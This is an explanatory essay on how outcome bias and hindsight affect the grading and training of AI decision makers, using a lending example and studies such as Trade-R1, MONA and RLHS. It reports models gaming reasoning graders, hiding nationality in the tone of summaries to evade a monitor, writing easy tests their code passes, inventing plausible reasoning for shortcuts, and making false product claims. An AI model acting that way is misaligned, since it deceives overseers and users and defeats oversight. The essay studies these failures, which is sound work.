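No published study appears to have repeated Baron and Hershey's test on current AI models by fixing the probabilities, varying only the result, and asking the models to rate the decision. The closest test used models from 2023 and early 2024. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023) gave four models a story about a risky action and asked how likely harm was. It then revealed either a harmless or a bad ending and asked again how likely harm had been. It also asked about recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment after the ending was revealed.

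The bad ending raised every rating from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, by 1.4 to 6.0 standard deviations. The largest effect among humans was 0.83 standard deviations. The gap is partly because the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, which inflates effects measured in standard deviations, but that can't account for effects of 5 or 6. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers, and only its two probability ratings shifted. The models had stated their own estimates before learning the ending, so recording an estimate first didn't prevent the shift.

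When GPT-4 saw both endings side by side, its ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly between them, though it still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. The same method reduced only some of the ending's effects on Claude 2.1's ratings and made most of its effects on Llama 2's ratings larger. An overseer could ask a grader to mark a loan decision under both possible results and check whether the marks agree, but would have to test whether this works for that grader.

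*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) studies hindsight in models' probability estimates and notes that earlier work on cognitive biases in language models found mixed patterns across model families and prompts. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether chance results distort the lessons that models write for themselves.

Each of Nakayashiki's 256 scenarios had two tools, one of which had succeeded clearly more often over hundreds of past runs. In a scripted run, an agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full record of both tools before picking a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

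Results for individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked the worse tool in this test, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. The effect was also about four times as large when the record didn't state that failures were independent. Without that statement, one failure could indicate a continuing fault, so some of the switching may have been a reasonable response to a possible common shock.

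Nakayashiki also told the writer to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, which lowered the rate of wrong choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that let the writer say that nothing needed to change lowered it to 3.1%. Neither instruction worked for every model. The experiment tested lessons rather than grades, but the result suggests that an overseer can't rely on an instruction alone to make a grader ignore luck.

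A grader may also see how a bank decided similar past applications. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, studied 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. They showed each model the written policy, the request and three near-copies of the request, each with a record of its past approval or denial. The records didn't include how those decisions turned out, so the study tests outcome bias only indirectly.

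One guest requested a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts when the similar cases were labeled DENY, and in all six when the same cases were labeled APPROVE. The table shows the average change in approvals across all requests, in percentage points.

| Model | Labels changed from DENY to APPROVE | Unlabelled cases that deserved approval, instead of ones that deserved denial |
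|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |

Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong cut the label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points, while telling it not to rely on them cut the effect only to 29.1. The largest models didn't follow the labels, but the facts of the other cases still influenced them. For example, a stay with ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience next to one with no water at all. So an overseer who removes the results from a set of comparison loans hasn't made the set neutral, because very strong past applications could make an acceptable one look weak.

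### Keeping the outcome from the grader

Hiding the result from the grader works poorly if the grader is a model whose training data include the years after the loan, because the date alone can reveal the recession. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models economic figures as agencies had published them in a given month and asked for hypotheses about where markets were heading. Jia then compared how pessimistic the models were about crisis months and calm months, with the date shown and with it hidden.

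Adding the date widened the gap in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three 2024 models that Jia could measure. When Jia attached false dates to the figures, the pessimism tended to follow the false date. A current model would therefore probably judge a loan file from early 2008 more harshly than the same file without a date. Hiding the date would also hide economic news that the grader needs, as it would in training.

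Asking the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem either. Jia cites a study in which models given this instruction still had a 52% performance gap compared with true ignorance. An older model might actually lack the later knowledge, but developers' stated cutoff dates are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it described a summit held on November 15. It may have guessed the date from earlier reports of a planned visit. Jia also found the opposite error, in models whose usable knowledge stopped as much as eight months before the stated date. An older model is also likely to be worse at judging credit.

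The documents can also reveal the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audited medical test cases built from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. These cases were much easier for models to diagnose than versions reconstructed from what was known when the patient arrived. A loan file a bank compiles after a default is likely to have the same flaw, since its author knows which details turned out to matter.

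Even the numbers may have changed since the decision. Paleka and colleagues point out that Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer show the original figures. A grader using the revised accounts would see little reason to have lent to the company. Later events can also affect search results, even when the search is limited to older pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

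The choice of files for review can also reveal the result. Baron and Hershey observe that governments rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. If a bank sends only failed loans for grading, the grader can work out that the borrower defaulted before reading the file. Mixing in repaid loans removes this clue. The most reliable method is to save the file when the loan officer decides and grade it before anyone knows the result, which also makes the grade available for training much sooner.

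### How courts judge past decisions

Courts nearly always know how a decision turned out, because people sue after something has gone wrong. American law has two standards meant to keep this knowledge from determining the ruling.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that company directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders challenging a decision must first disprove one of these, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence in gathering information. Otherwise the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors were liable for the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. The court found that the warning signs shareholders listed were evidence of a worsening market but didn't show bad faith.

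Directors can also be held liable under the rule for a decision that turned out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company for far more than its market price. The Delaware Supreme Court still held them liable, because they had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting without studying the company's value or reading the agreement. Courts applying the rule therefore examine how directors reached a decision, including what they read, whom they consulted and what they stood to gain. An AI loan officer can easily produce an impressive record of such a process, so an overseer who copied the rule would need to check that the recorded work had influenced the decision.

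Negligence law looks more closely at the substance. It asks whether a reasonable person would have taken more care, given the risks that were foreseeable at the time. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is negligent if its cost $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

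By this formula, skipping the $20 call in the bakery's file was careless, because the call cost less than the expected loss of 0.05 × $820 = $41. The formula needs a record of the probabilities and costs as they looked beforehand, and many files don't contain one.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an inexpensive precaution. An ex ante grader can also penalize a mistake that every lender makes, which a reward based on comparison with peers can't do.

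Hindsight can still bias judges who apply this standard. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes one explanation, that people look for the causes of an event and largely ignore earlier facts that pointed the other way. After the bakery's default, a judge may notice one slow month in its accounts and overlook two years of steady sales.

Negligence law also requires that the carelessness caused the harm. If the bakery kept its largest customer and failed because of the recession, the lender's investors couldn't recover their loss by proving that the loan officer had skipped the call. That requirement makes sense when deciding who should pay, but an overseer grading the loan officer should ignore it, because skipping the call was equally careless whether or not it caused the loss.

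## Training on graded reasoning

A developer can base the reward entirely on a grade given to the model's reasoning before the outcome is known, or combine that grade with the outcome. Using the grade alone prevents a recession from affecting the reward, but the model then learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including reasoning the grader overrates by mistake.

### Combining the grade with the outcome

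Suppose the grader correctly estimates the average value of each approval, +476 for the bakery and −1,360 for the applicant with no regular income. The actual rewards were −10,000 and +800. If the developer trains on a weighted average of grade and outcome, the bakery's approval scores higher than the other applicant's only when the grade has more than 85% of the weight.

Over a large portfolio, the grade needs much less weight, because it only has to outweigh the common shock. Loans like the bakery's average −280 in a recession year, and reckless loans average +260 in a boom year, so the sound lender scores higher once the grade has about 23% of the weight.

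Training on graded reasoning works only if the grades are accurate. If the grader overestimates the risk of every bakery, the error affects all bakery loans at once, and grading more of them doesn't remove it. A biased grader distorts the reward much as a common shock does, except that the distortion doesn't end when the economy recovers.

The developer can also make one signal conditional on the other. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a method for programming tasks that rewards good reasoning only if the code works. That suits programming, where working code is strong evidence of sound reasoning. In lending, the same rule would give no credit for approving the bakery's loan or, in a recession, for many of the best decisions. The developer could instead count a profit only if the reasoning passes. Then the reckless approval would get no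 reward for its lucky repayment, but the bakery's default would still count against a sound approval.

### From checking proofs to checking judgments

Researchers developed process supervision, the grading of individual reasoning steps, on mathematics problems. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared it with training on final answers alone on school arithmetic problems. Models trained on final answers got 16.6% of problems wrong, and models trained to imitate human solutions got 14.8% wrong. But among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% of those from the answer-trained models contained a faulty step, compared with 4.4% of those from the imitation-trained models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits this study and a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues with showing that AI graders trained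 on individual steps are more reliable than those trained on final answers.

A person can check a line of arithmetic by reading it, though raters still disagree. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a fault and 22.8% if one were enough. A loan officer's reasoning is harder to check. "Steady sales make this borrower low-risk" is a claim about how often such borrowers default, and nobody can work out by logic whether the PD is 3% or 6%. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that research on reasoning graders has focused on formal problems, and that tasks based on retrieved documents also require the grader to check each step against the evidence. In lending, the grader must also judge how much weight the evidence deserves.

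Developers sometimes avoid this problem by labelling steps according to the outcomes that followed. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that when AI agents act outside mathematics, the correctness of a single action isn't clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. In a recession, developers using those estimates would label "steady sales and little debt" a bad reason to lend, so the grade would again depend on the shock.

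Results are a better guide to reasoning in mathematics because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues found that a grader trained only on final answers agreed more closely with human marks for each step than with the final-answer labels. They expect the agreement to be weaker in other fields. A grader trained on one year's loans could easily learn which borrowers happened to do well that year.

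### The reward in Trade-R1

Sun and colleagues designed Trade-R1 to learn from noisy stock returns without reinforcing lucky guesses. Each trading day, the model reads a news summary and picks stocks according to one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. The market reward $r$ is the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies.

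A second model grades the reasoning. The full input, about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), is too long to check reliably, so the system first retrieves passages that name the chosen stocks and closely match the model's answer. The grader then makes three comparisons, shown here with examples from lending.

| Check | What the grader compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Evidence and reasoning | The reasoning mentions savings that the bank statements don't show |
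| Deduction | Reasoning and decision | The reasoning describes a weak borrower, but the officer approves the loan |
| Consistency | Evidence and decision | The file shows repeated missed payments, but the officer approves the loan |

Each check gives a score from 0 to 1, and their average is the reasoning score $s$. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining it with the market reward. The additive reward is $r + 2s$. The asymmetric reward is

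$$G(r,s) = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The table compares both with the simple product $r \times s$.

| Reasoning score | Market reward | Additive | Asymmetric | Simple product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2 | +3.8 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | +2 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | −2 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.3 | −2 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |

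The simple product creates a bad incentive because a lower reasoning score makes a loss smaller. A model trained on it averaged a reasoning score of 0.711 on profitable picks but only 0.578 on losing ones. With the asymmetric reward, the average score on losing picks was 0.966.

The asymmetric reward still can't rank a sound pick that lost money above a reckless one that made money, because it keeps every gain positive and every loss negative. The additive reward can do so if the difference in returns is small. For example, a pick with a reasoning score of 0.9 that lost 0.5 gets +1.3, while one with a score of 0.3 that gained 0.5 gets +1.1.

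Sun and colleagues argue that the asymmetric reward reduces noise because a lucky pick will have a low reasoning score. But none of the three checks depends on what the market did next, so a well-argued pick can be just as lucky as a badly argued one. When a well-argued pick gains by luck, the formula multiplies that gain by up to 1.5.

The formula can also encourage risk-taking, because it weights gains more than losses when the reasoning score is above 0.75. The trained model averaged 0.974 on Chinese stocks, and at that score the formula multiplies gains by 1.474 and losses by 1.026. A stock that is equally likely to beat the index by 5 points or trail it by 5 then has an expected reward of +1.12, although its expected excess return is zero. If the margin is only 1 point either way, the expected reward is +0.22.

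### What Trade-R1's results support

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese stocks from July 2024 to June 2025, without any US data. They then tested it on Chinese and US stocks from the following four months. The margins are one standard deviation across five runs.

| Training reward | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US | Hallucination rate, US |
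|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.897 | 0.019 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.774 | 0.069 |
| Excess return only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.437 | 0.225 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.659 | 0.141 |
| Additive | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.956 | 0.004 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.758 | 0.092 |
| Asymmetric | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.974 | 0.001 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.777 | 0.080 |

The most useful result is that training on excess return alone halved the reasoning score and raised the hallucination rate about twelvefold, while returns in China went up. A developer who looked only at returns would have thought the model had improved. With the asymmetric reward, the model avoided this damage and earned about the same return.

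The score of 0.974 is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because the training rewarded that score. On US stocks, the asymmetric model's reasoning score barely improved, from 0.774 before training to 0.777 after, and its hallucination rate got slightly worse.

Every trained model also earned less on US stocks than the untrained one. Sun and colleagues say the asymmetric reward generalizes better across markets, but this is true only compared with the other trained models, and even then the spreads overlap.

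The spreads also don't reflect most of the luck that comes from the market. The five runs differ in their training but are all tested on the same four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. The CSI 300 rose 17.9% in that time and the S&P 500 rose 10.4%. In a rising market, a model can beat the index by choosing stocks that swing more than the index. In both countries, the index had a better Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) than any of the trained models: 3.31 against at most 3.07 in China, and 2.42 against at most 1.95 in the US. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method over a full market cycle.

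The quality of the grading matters too. When the grader had to read the whole input instead of selected passages, the return in China fell to 26.5%, below that of the untrained model. But selecting passages could leave out evidence about a common shock, because a warning about the whole economy may not name any company. Choosing passages that resemble the model's answer may also favour evidence that agrees with it.

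### Consistent reasoning and sound probabilities

Suppose two loan officers read the bakery's file. One reports a PD of 3% and approves the loan, while the other reports 15% and refuses it. Both cite real facts from the file and reach decisions that follow from their reasoning, so both could pass all three of Trade-R1's checks. Yet refusing the loan gives up $476 on average. To tell which estimate is better, the grader needs the default rate among similar borrowers, which can come only from past outcomes.

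In a sample output from the Trade-R1 paper, a model recommended buying five stocks without evidence that they fit the requested investment style. The style called for distressed companies with new management and falling debt. The model noted repeatedly that the news mentioned neither at any of the companies. It recommended the stocks anyway, mostly because the companies' results had beaten forecasts, and suggested that restructuring might explain those results. The instructions allowed it to report that there was no opportunity.

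The written reasoning may also have little to do with how the model reached its decision. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls it implicit reward hacking when a model takes a shortcut to a reward and hides it behind plausible but invented reasoning. An AI loan officer could remember from its training data that borrowers in one region did well, approve a loan for that reason, and then cite the borrower's steady sales as the reason. Xu and colleagues note that unfaithful reasoning is especially hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome when the model decides.

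### How models exploit reasoning graders

Training can turn a grader's small errors into large ones, because the model keeps trying answers and training reinforces those that score well. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems, using only a reasoning grader's scores as the reward. With one grader, Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the model never solved more than 3–4% of the problems.

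Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from style by rephrasing the trained model's solutions to a separate set of problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from wording that the grader rewarded.

A second grader, from the Qwen family, checked only for wrong steps. Within 100 training steps, the model was getting perfect scores from it by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no errors but doesn't solve anything. A loan officer could similarly write careful generalities that no grader could fault.

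These failures may be worse than usual because the model was small and the problems were hard. A model that can solve almost none of the problems has few legitimate ways to raise its score. A more capable model would have more, but it might also find subtler ways to exploit the grading.

Larger models can find such tricks too. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached a perfect reward within 50 to 100 training steps when its answers had no format rules. It attempted the assigned problem and then added a different, solved problem, and the grader gave the whole response full marks. When the reward included the average score of the individual solution steps, the model wrote more and more of them. The 2025 survey also reports models padding their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps. In a loan file, the padding could be true facts that are irrelevant to the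 risk.

Testing a grader before training may not reveal these weaknesses. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, a larger version of the Skywork grader lowered its scores by only 0.02 on average, so it looked insensitive to style. The Qwen grader also resisted attempts to raise its scores by inserting specially chosen strings of text, yet a model trained against it quickly learned to exploit it. A developer therefore needs to train a model against the grader in a trial run and check the results with a separate measure.

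Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that small changes to an AI judge's set-up, such as the order of the options, can change scores by as much as the improvements researchers report. They recommend altering the prompts, trying to fool the judge, and reporting how often different judges agree. Agreement doesn't prove the judges are right, since judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

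### Conformity to the grader

A model can also earn high marks by adopting the grader's opinions. Suppose a grader believes that every bakery has a PD of 9%. That is above the break-even point of 7.4%, so the grader gives the best marks for refusing them all. A model trained on those marks will turn away sound bakeries and give up $476 on each. Nobody will discover the error from the results, because a refused loan can neither default nor be repaid.

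There is little direct evidence on how strongly this happens. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related measure of how much a model's answers change when a user expresses different preferences. It was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on evaluators' immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training on ratings given after evaluators saw simulated consequences. These changes are small and reported without margins of error. They also concern agreement with users rather than with a grader's views on credit.

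### Approval given in advance

Some proposals change when the evaluator gives feedback. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want an overseer to approve each step before anyone sees its consequences. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step also gets credit for later rewards, so a model can learn to prepare a trick in one step and use it in the next. With MONA, the reward for step $i$ is

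$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

In one of their experiments, an AI rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

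With ordinary training, the AI learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The AI wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English and otherwise identical. The monitor almost never objected. Changing the nationalities in the applications greatly reduced the AI's score, which showed that its decisions depended on them. The change did not affect the AI trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

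The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it rewarded the AI for mentioning nationality, and the AI still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

In another experiment, an AI wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then programs that passed those tests but failed better, independent ones. The AI trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the independent ones.

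The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the score that a frozen copy of the AI obtained by finishing the task. The AI again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. Even a prediction market could have the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on the higher score it would bring.

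A later recession can't affect approval given in advance, and such approval also protects human overseers from outcome bias. But MONA's loan experiment still rewarded the final decision for matching the correct answer. If a real lender copied that design and used repayment as the correct answer, a recession would still affect the reward for the final decision. To avoid this, the lender would have to base that reward on approval too.

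MONA also can't stop a model from flattering the overseer in a single step, and the model won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues think these drawbacks outweigh MONA's benefits for the systems of early 2025, and recommend it mainly for more capable ones.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang and colleagues propose almost the opposite. They argue that an AI can manipulate an evaluator's prediction, for example by making a product sound better than it is. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), another model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and the evaluator sees the simulation before giving feedback.

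The main test of the method used a shopping assistant. It had information about the products' features, and the customer had to ask for it. A customer's utility was −1 for buying a product without a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest available price divided by the price paid. A large language model acted as the evaluator during training, and 200 people then used the trained assistants.

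| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants seemed equally good at first, but the one trained on immediate feedback had learned to make false claims, such as saying that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. An overseer who approves loans in advance, based only on the AI's description of the borrower, could be misled in the same way.

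Despite the word "hindsight", the evaluator never sees the real outcome, so a real recession doesn't affect the reward, just as it doesn't with approval in advance. But the shopping experiment involved almost no luck, because a television either has a feature or lacks it. For a loan, using a single simulated future would make the reward depend on luck again, since one simulated bakery in 33 would default. The evaluator would need to see the average of many futures, with the economy simulated separately in each. Averaging about 60 would reduce the standard error to half of the bakery's expected profit of $476.

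The simulator would also need an accurate estimate of how often recessions happen. Liang and colleagues found that a weaker simulator still worked fairly well for shopping, with a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a stronger one and −0.71 for immediate feedback. But in lending, misestimating the chance of a recession could reverse the feedback for borrowers near the break-even point.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS addresses flattery, which takes only one step, but argue that feedback based on consequences lets models learn tricks that take several steps. Their experiment with the frozen copy supports this, although it used a score that rewarded discrimination. In the shopping experiment, the score measured what the customer wanted, so the assistant had less to gain from a trick. A lender that wants fair decisions but measures only profit is closer to the MONA experiment,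 and simulating the consequences more accurately wouldn't make its decisions fairer.

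## Choosing between outcomes and ex ante grades

An overseer has to choose between outcomes, which are noisy, and ex ante grades, which may be biased. A recession may make the better lender look worse this year, but results from enough separate years will rank the lenders correctly. A grader can judge a decision on the day it is made, but a grader who overrates one kind of borrower this year will probably overrate it next year too.

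### How many years of results outweigh a grader

Take the earlier lenders again, A with a true PD of 2% and B with a true PD of 4%. Suppose the overseer sees $T$ years of results for each, and no year appears in both records. In the one-factor model, a very large portfolio's default rate in year $t$ satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{default rate}_t) = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD}) - \sqrt{\rho}\,Z_t}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

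On this converted scale the economy simply adds or subtracts an amount each year, so the overseer can average it out. If the years are independent, one lender's average has variance $\rho/((1-\rho)T)$, and the difference between the two lenders' averages has twice that. Dividing the expected difference by its standard deviation cancels the $1-\rho$ and gives

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.04)-\Phi^{-1}(0.02)}{\sqrt{2\rho/T}} = \frac{0.303}{\sqrt{0.30/T}} = 0.553\sqrt{T}$$

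The chance of ranking the lenders correctly is therefore $\Phi(0.553\sqrt{T})$. Compare that with a grader who has an 80% chance of picking the better lender:

| Years of results for each lender | Results alone | Results combined with the grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 82% |
| 2 | 78% | 85% |
| 3 | 83% | 88% |
| 5 | 89% | 92% |
| 9 | 95% | 96% |

The grader's scores are a better guide than the outcomes for the first two years, and a worse one from the third year on. Combining the two works better than using either alone, provided the overseer weights them correctly and the grader's errors are unrelated to the economy. The second condition fails if the grader knows about the recession and marks everyone down for it.

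For a grader who is right with probability $a$, the break-even number of years is

$$T^* = \left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{0.553}\right)^2$$

It takes six years of results to judge more accurately than a grader who is right 90% of the time, and eighteen years to judge more accurately than one who is right 99% of the time. A grader who is right less than 71% of the time is less accurate than a single year of results.

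The 80% must refer to the grader's overall verdict on the two lenders, not to single loans. If a grader picked the better of two loans 80% of the time and made its mistakes independently, a majority vote over 25 pairs would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Bias prevents this, because a grader biased towards the way lender B writes its files will favour B in every pair, however many it compares.

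The calculation also assumes that both lenders have the same $\rho$ and that their PDs never change. An overseer who averages the raw default rates is right slightly less often, roughly 92% of the time after nine years, because one very bad year can dominate the average. The gap between the lenders' PDs matters more. If B's true PD were 3%, it would take eight years for results to become more accurate than the 80% grader, and if it were 8%, one year would be enough. A real grader would probably find the 3% case harder too.

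Persistence lengthens the wait, because a second bad year in the same recession adds little new information. If neighbouring years have correlation $\psi$, and the correlation fades to $\psi^k$ for years that are $k$ apart, the average of $T$ values of $Z$ has variance

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)\psi^k\right]$$

Persistence multiplies the variance by the term in brackets. Dividing $T$ by that term gives the effective number of independent years in the record.

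| $\psi$ | Correct after three years | Correct after nine years | Years needed to beat the 80% grader | Years needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 95% | 3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 77% | 87% | 5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 73% | 77% | 15 | 75 |

The eight years of data that Casellina and colleagues used suggest a correlation of about 0.4, and the highest value they tried was 0.8. Unlike their model, the table keeps the overall size of economic swings fixed. Even so, at 0.8 no developer could wait for enough separate years of results to settle the question.

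### An order of preference

If both lenders' results come from the same year, $Z$ drops out of the comparison and only idiosyncratic noise remains. In an average year, the results rank the lenders correctly about 78% of the time with 100 loans each, counting ties as half right. This rises to about 86% with 200 loans each and 99% with 1,000. With enough loans, results can therefore be more accurate than the 80% grader in the first year.

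An overseer should, whenever possible, compare decision makers that faced the same shock. In a simulator, the developer can arrange this for both training and tests. Sakib tested every version of the back-office agent against the same schedules of random faults, so no version got an easier schedule. With real outcomes, the overseer has to check that the decision makers were equally exposed to the shock.

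If no fair comparison within one shock is possible, the overseer should rely mainly on ex ante grades until the results cover enough separate shocks. The overseer can then rely mainly on results and use them to check the grader. When one year of results favours one lender and a grader with 80% accuracy favours the other, the grader is right 62% of the time. After three independent years the results are slightly more likely to be right, and after nine they are right 83% of the time.

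The overseer needs an estimate of the grader's accuracy from the start. It could write artificial loan files with known default probabilities and see how often the grader ranks them correctly.

### When to change the order

Realized outcomes should replace a grader that is easily gamed. A grader that was right 80% of the time before training may be right only 60% of the time about a model that has learned to game it, and a single year of results is then the better guide. The overseer therefore has to measure the grader's accuracy again on the trained model's own files.

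Outcomes are also the better choice when they arrive quickly and independently. The formula uses the number of separate shocks, which need not be a year apart. A model that predicts failures in unrelated machines might produce nine separate sets of results in nine weeks, and grading its reasoning would then add work for little benefit.

Sometimes the judgment being assessed is how much exposure to the shock to take on, as when a lender chooses how much to lend to property developers. Comparing lenders within the same year doesn't help if the year is calm, and a grader may miss a concentration that is visible only across the whole portfolio. A stress test, which bank regulators run regularly, works better. The overseer specifies a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with a fall in property prices, and calculates how much the current portfolio would lose.

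The earlier lender with a 2% PD lent mostly to builders and hotels and had a $\rho$ of 0.30, while the one with a 4% PD lent to people with secure jobs and had a $\rho$ of 0.05. In a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, the model gives default rates of 33% for the first lender and 14% for the second. The overseer can calculate these rates without waiting for a recession.

A stress test doesn't establish how likely the scenario is, so it can't determine whether the extra profit in ordinary years justifies the risk. The link it assumes between the economy and defaults also comes from old records. And a model that knows the scenario could build a portfolio that survives that scenario and few others, so the overseer should use several scenarios and keep some secret.

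### Experiments on people

Employers face much the same choice, which psychologists have studied as a question of accountability. The National Academies break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences. People answer for their results under outcome accountability, which resembles an outcome reward, and for how they reached a decision under process accountability, which resembles an ex ante grade. Hybrid systems hold people accountable for both.

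Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviewed the early experiments and asked when accountability weakens people's biases, strengthens them or has no effect. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* describes the pattern in the findings. People think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, and if they don't know what their audience wants to hear. When they do know, they drift towards the audience's view. When they are asked to explain themselves only after deciding, they tend to defend what they have already done.

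Most laboratory studies favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that it improved the calibration of probability judgments and made people less likely to keep investing in failing projects. But the paper gives two reasons to doubt that these results carry over to workplaces. Participants usually did not know which procedures the evaluator considered good, so they had to think broadly, whereas employees know the approved procedure and can just follow it. The experimenters also tended to treat the process groups with more respect, by promising them an interview about their thinking, while some outcome groups got only a bonus for good results.

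The benefit may also depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability consistently improved judgments on fairly simple tasks, but not on complex ones, in which the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Later experiments didn't find a benefit even on simple tasks. In one, 144 people practised a complex task, estimating how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. Some had to justify 20 of their 250 practice estimates well enough for a stranger to reproduce them, but this made no difference to accuracy. A second experiment found no difference on a simpler task.

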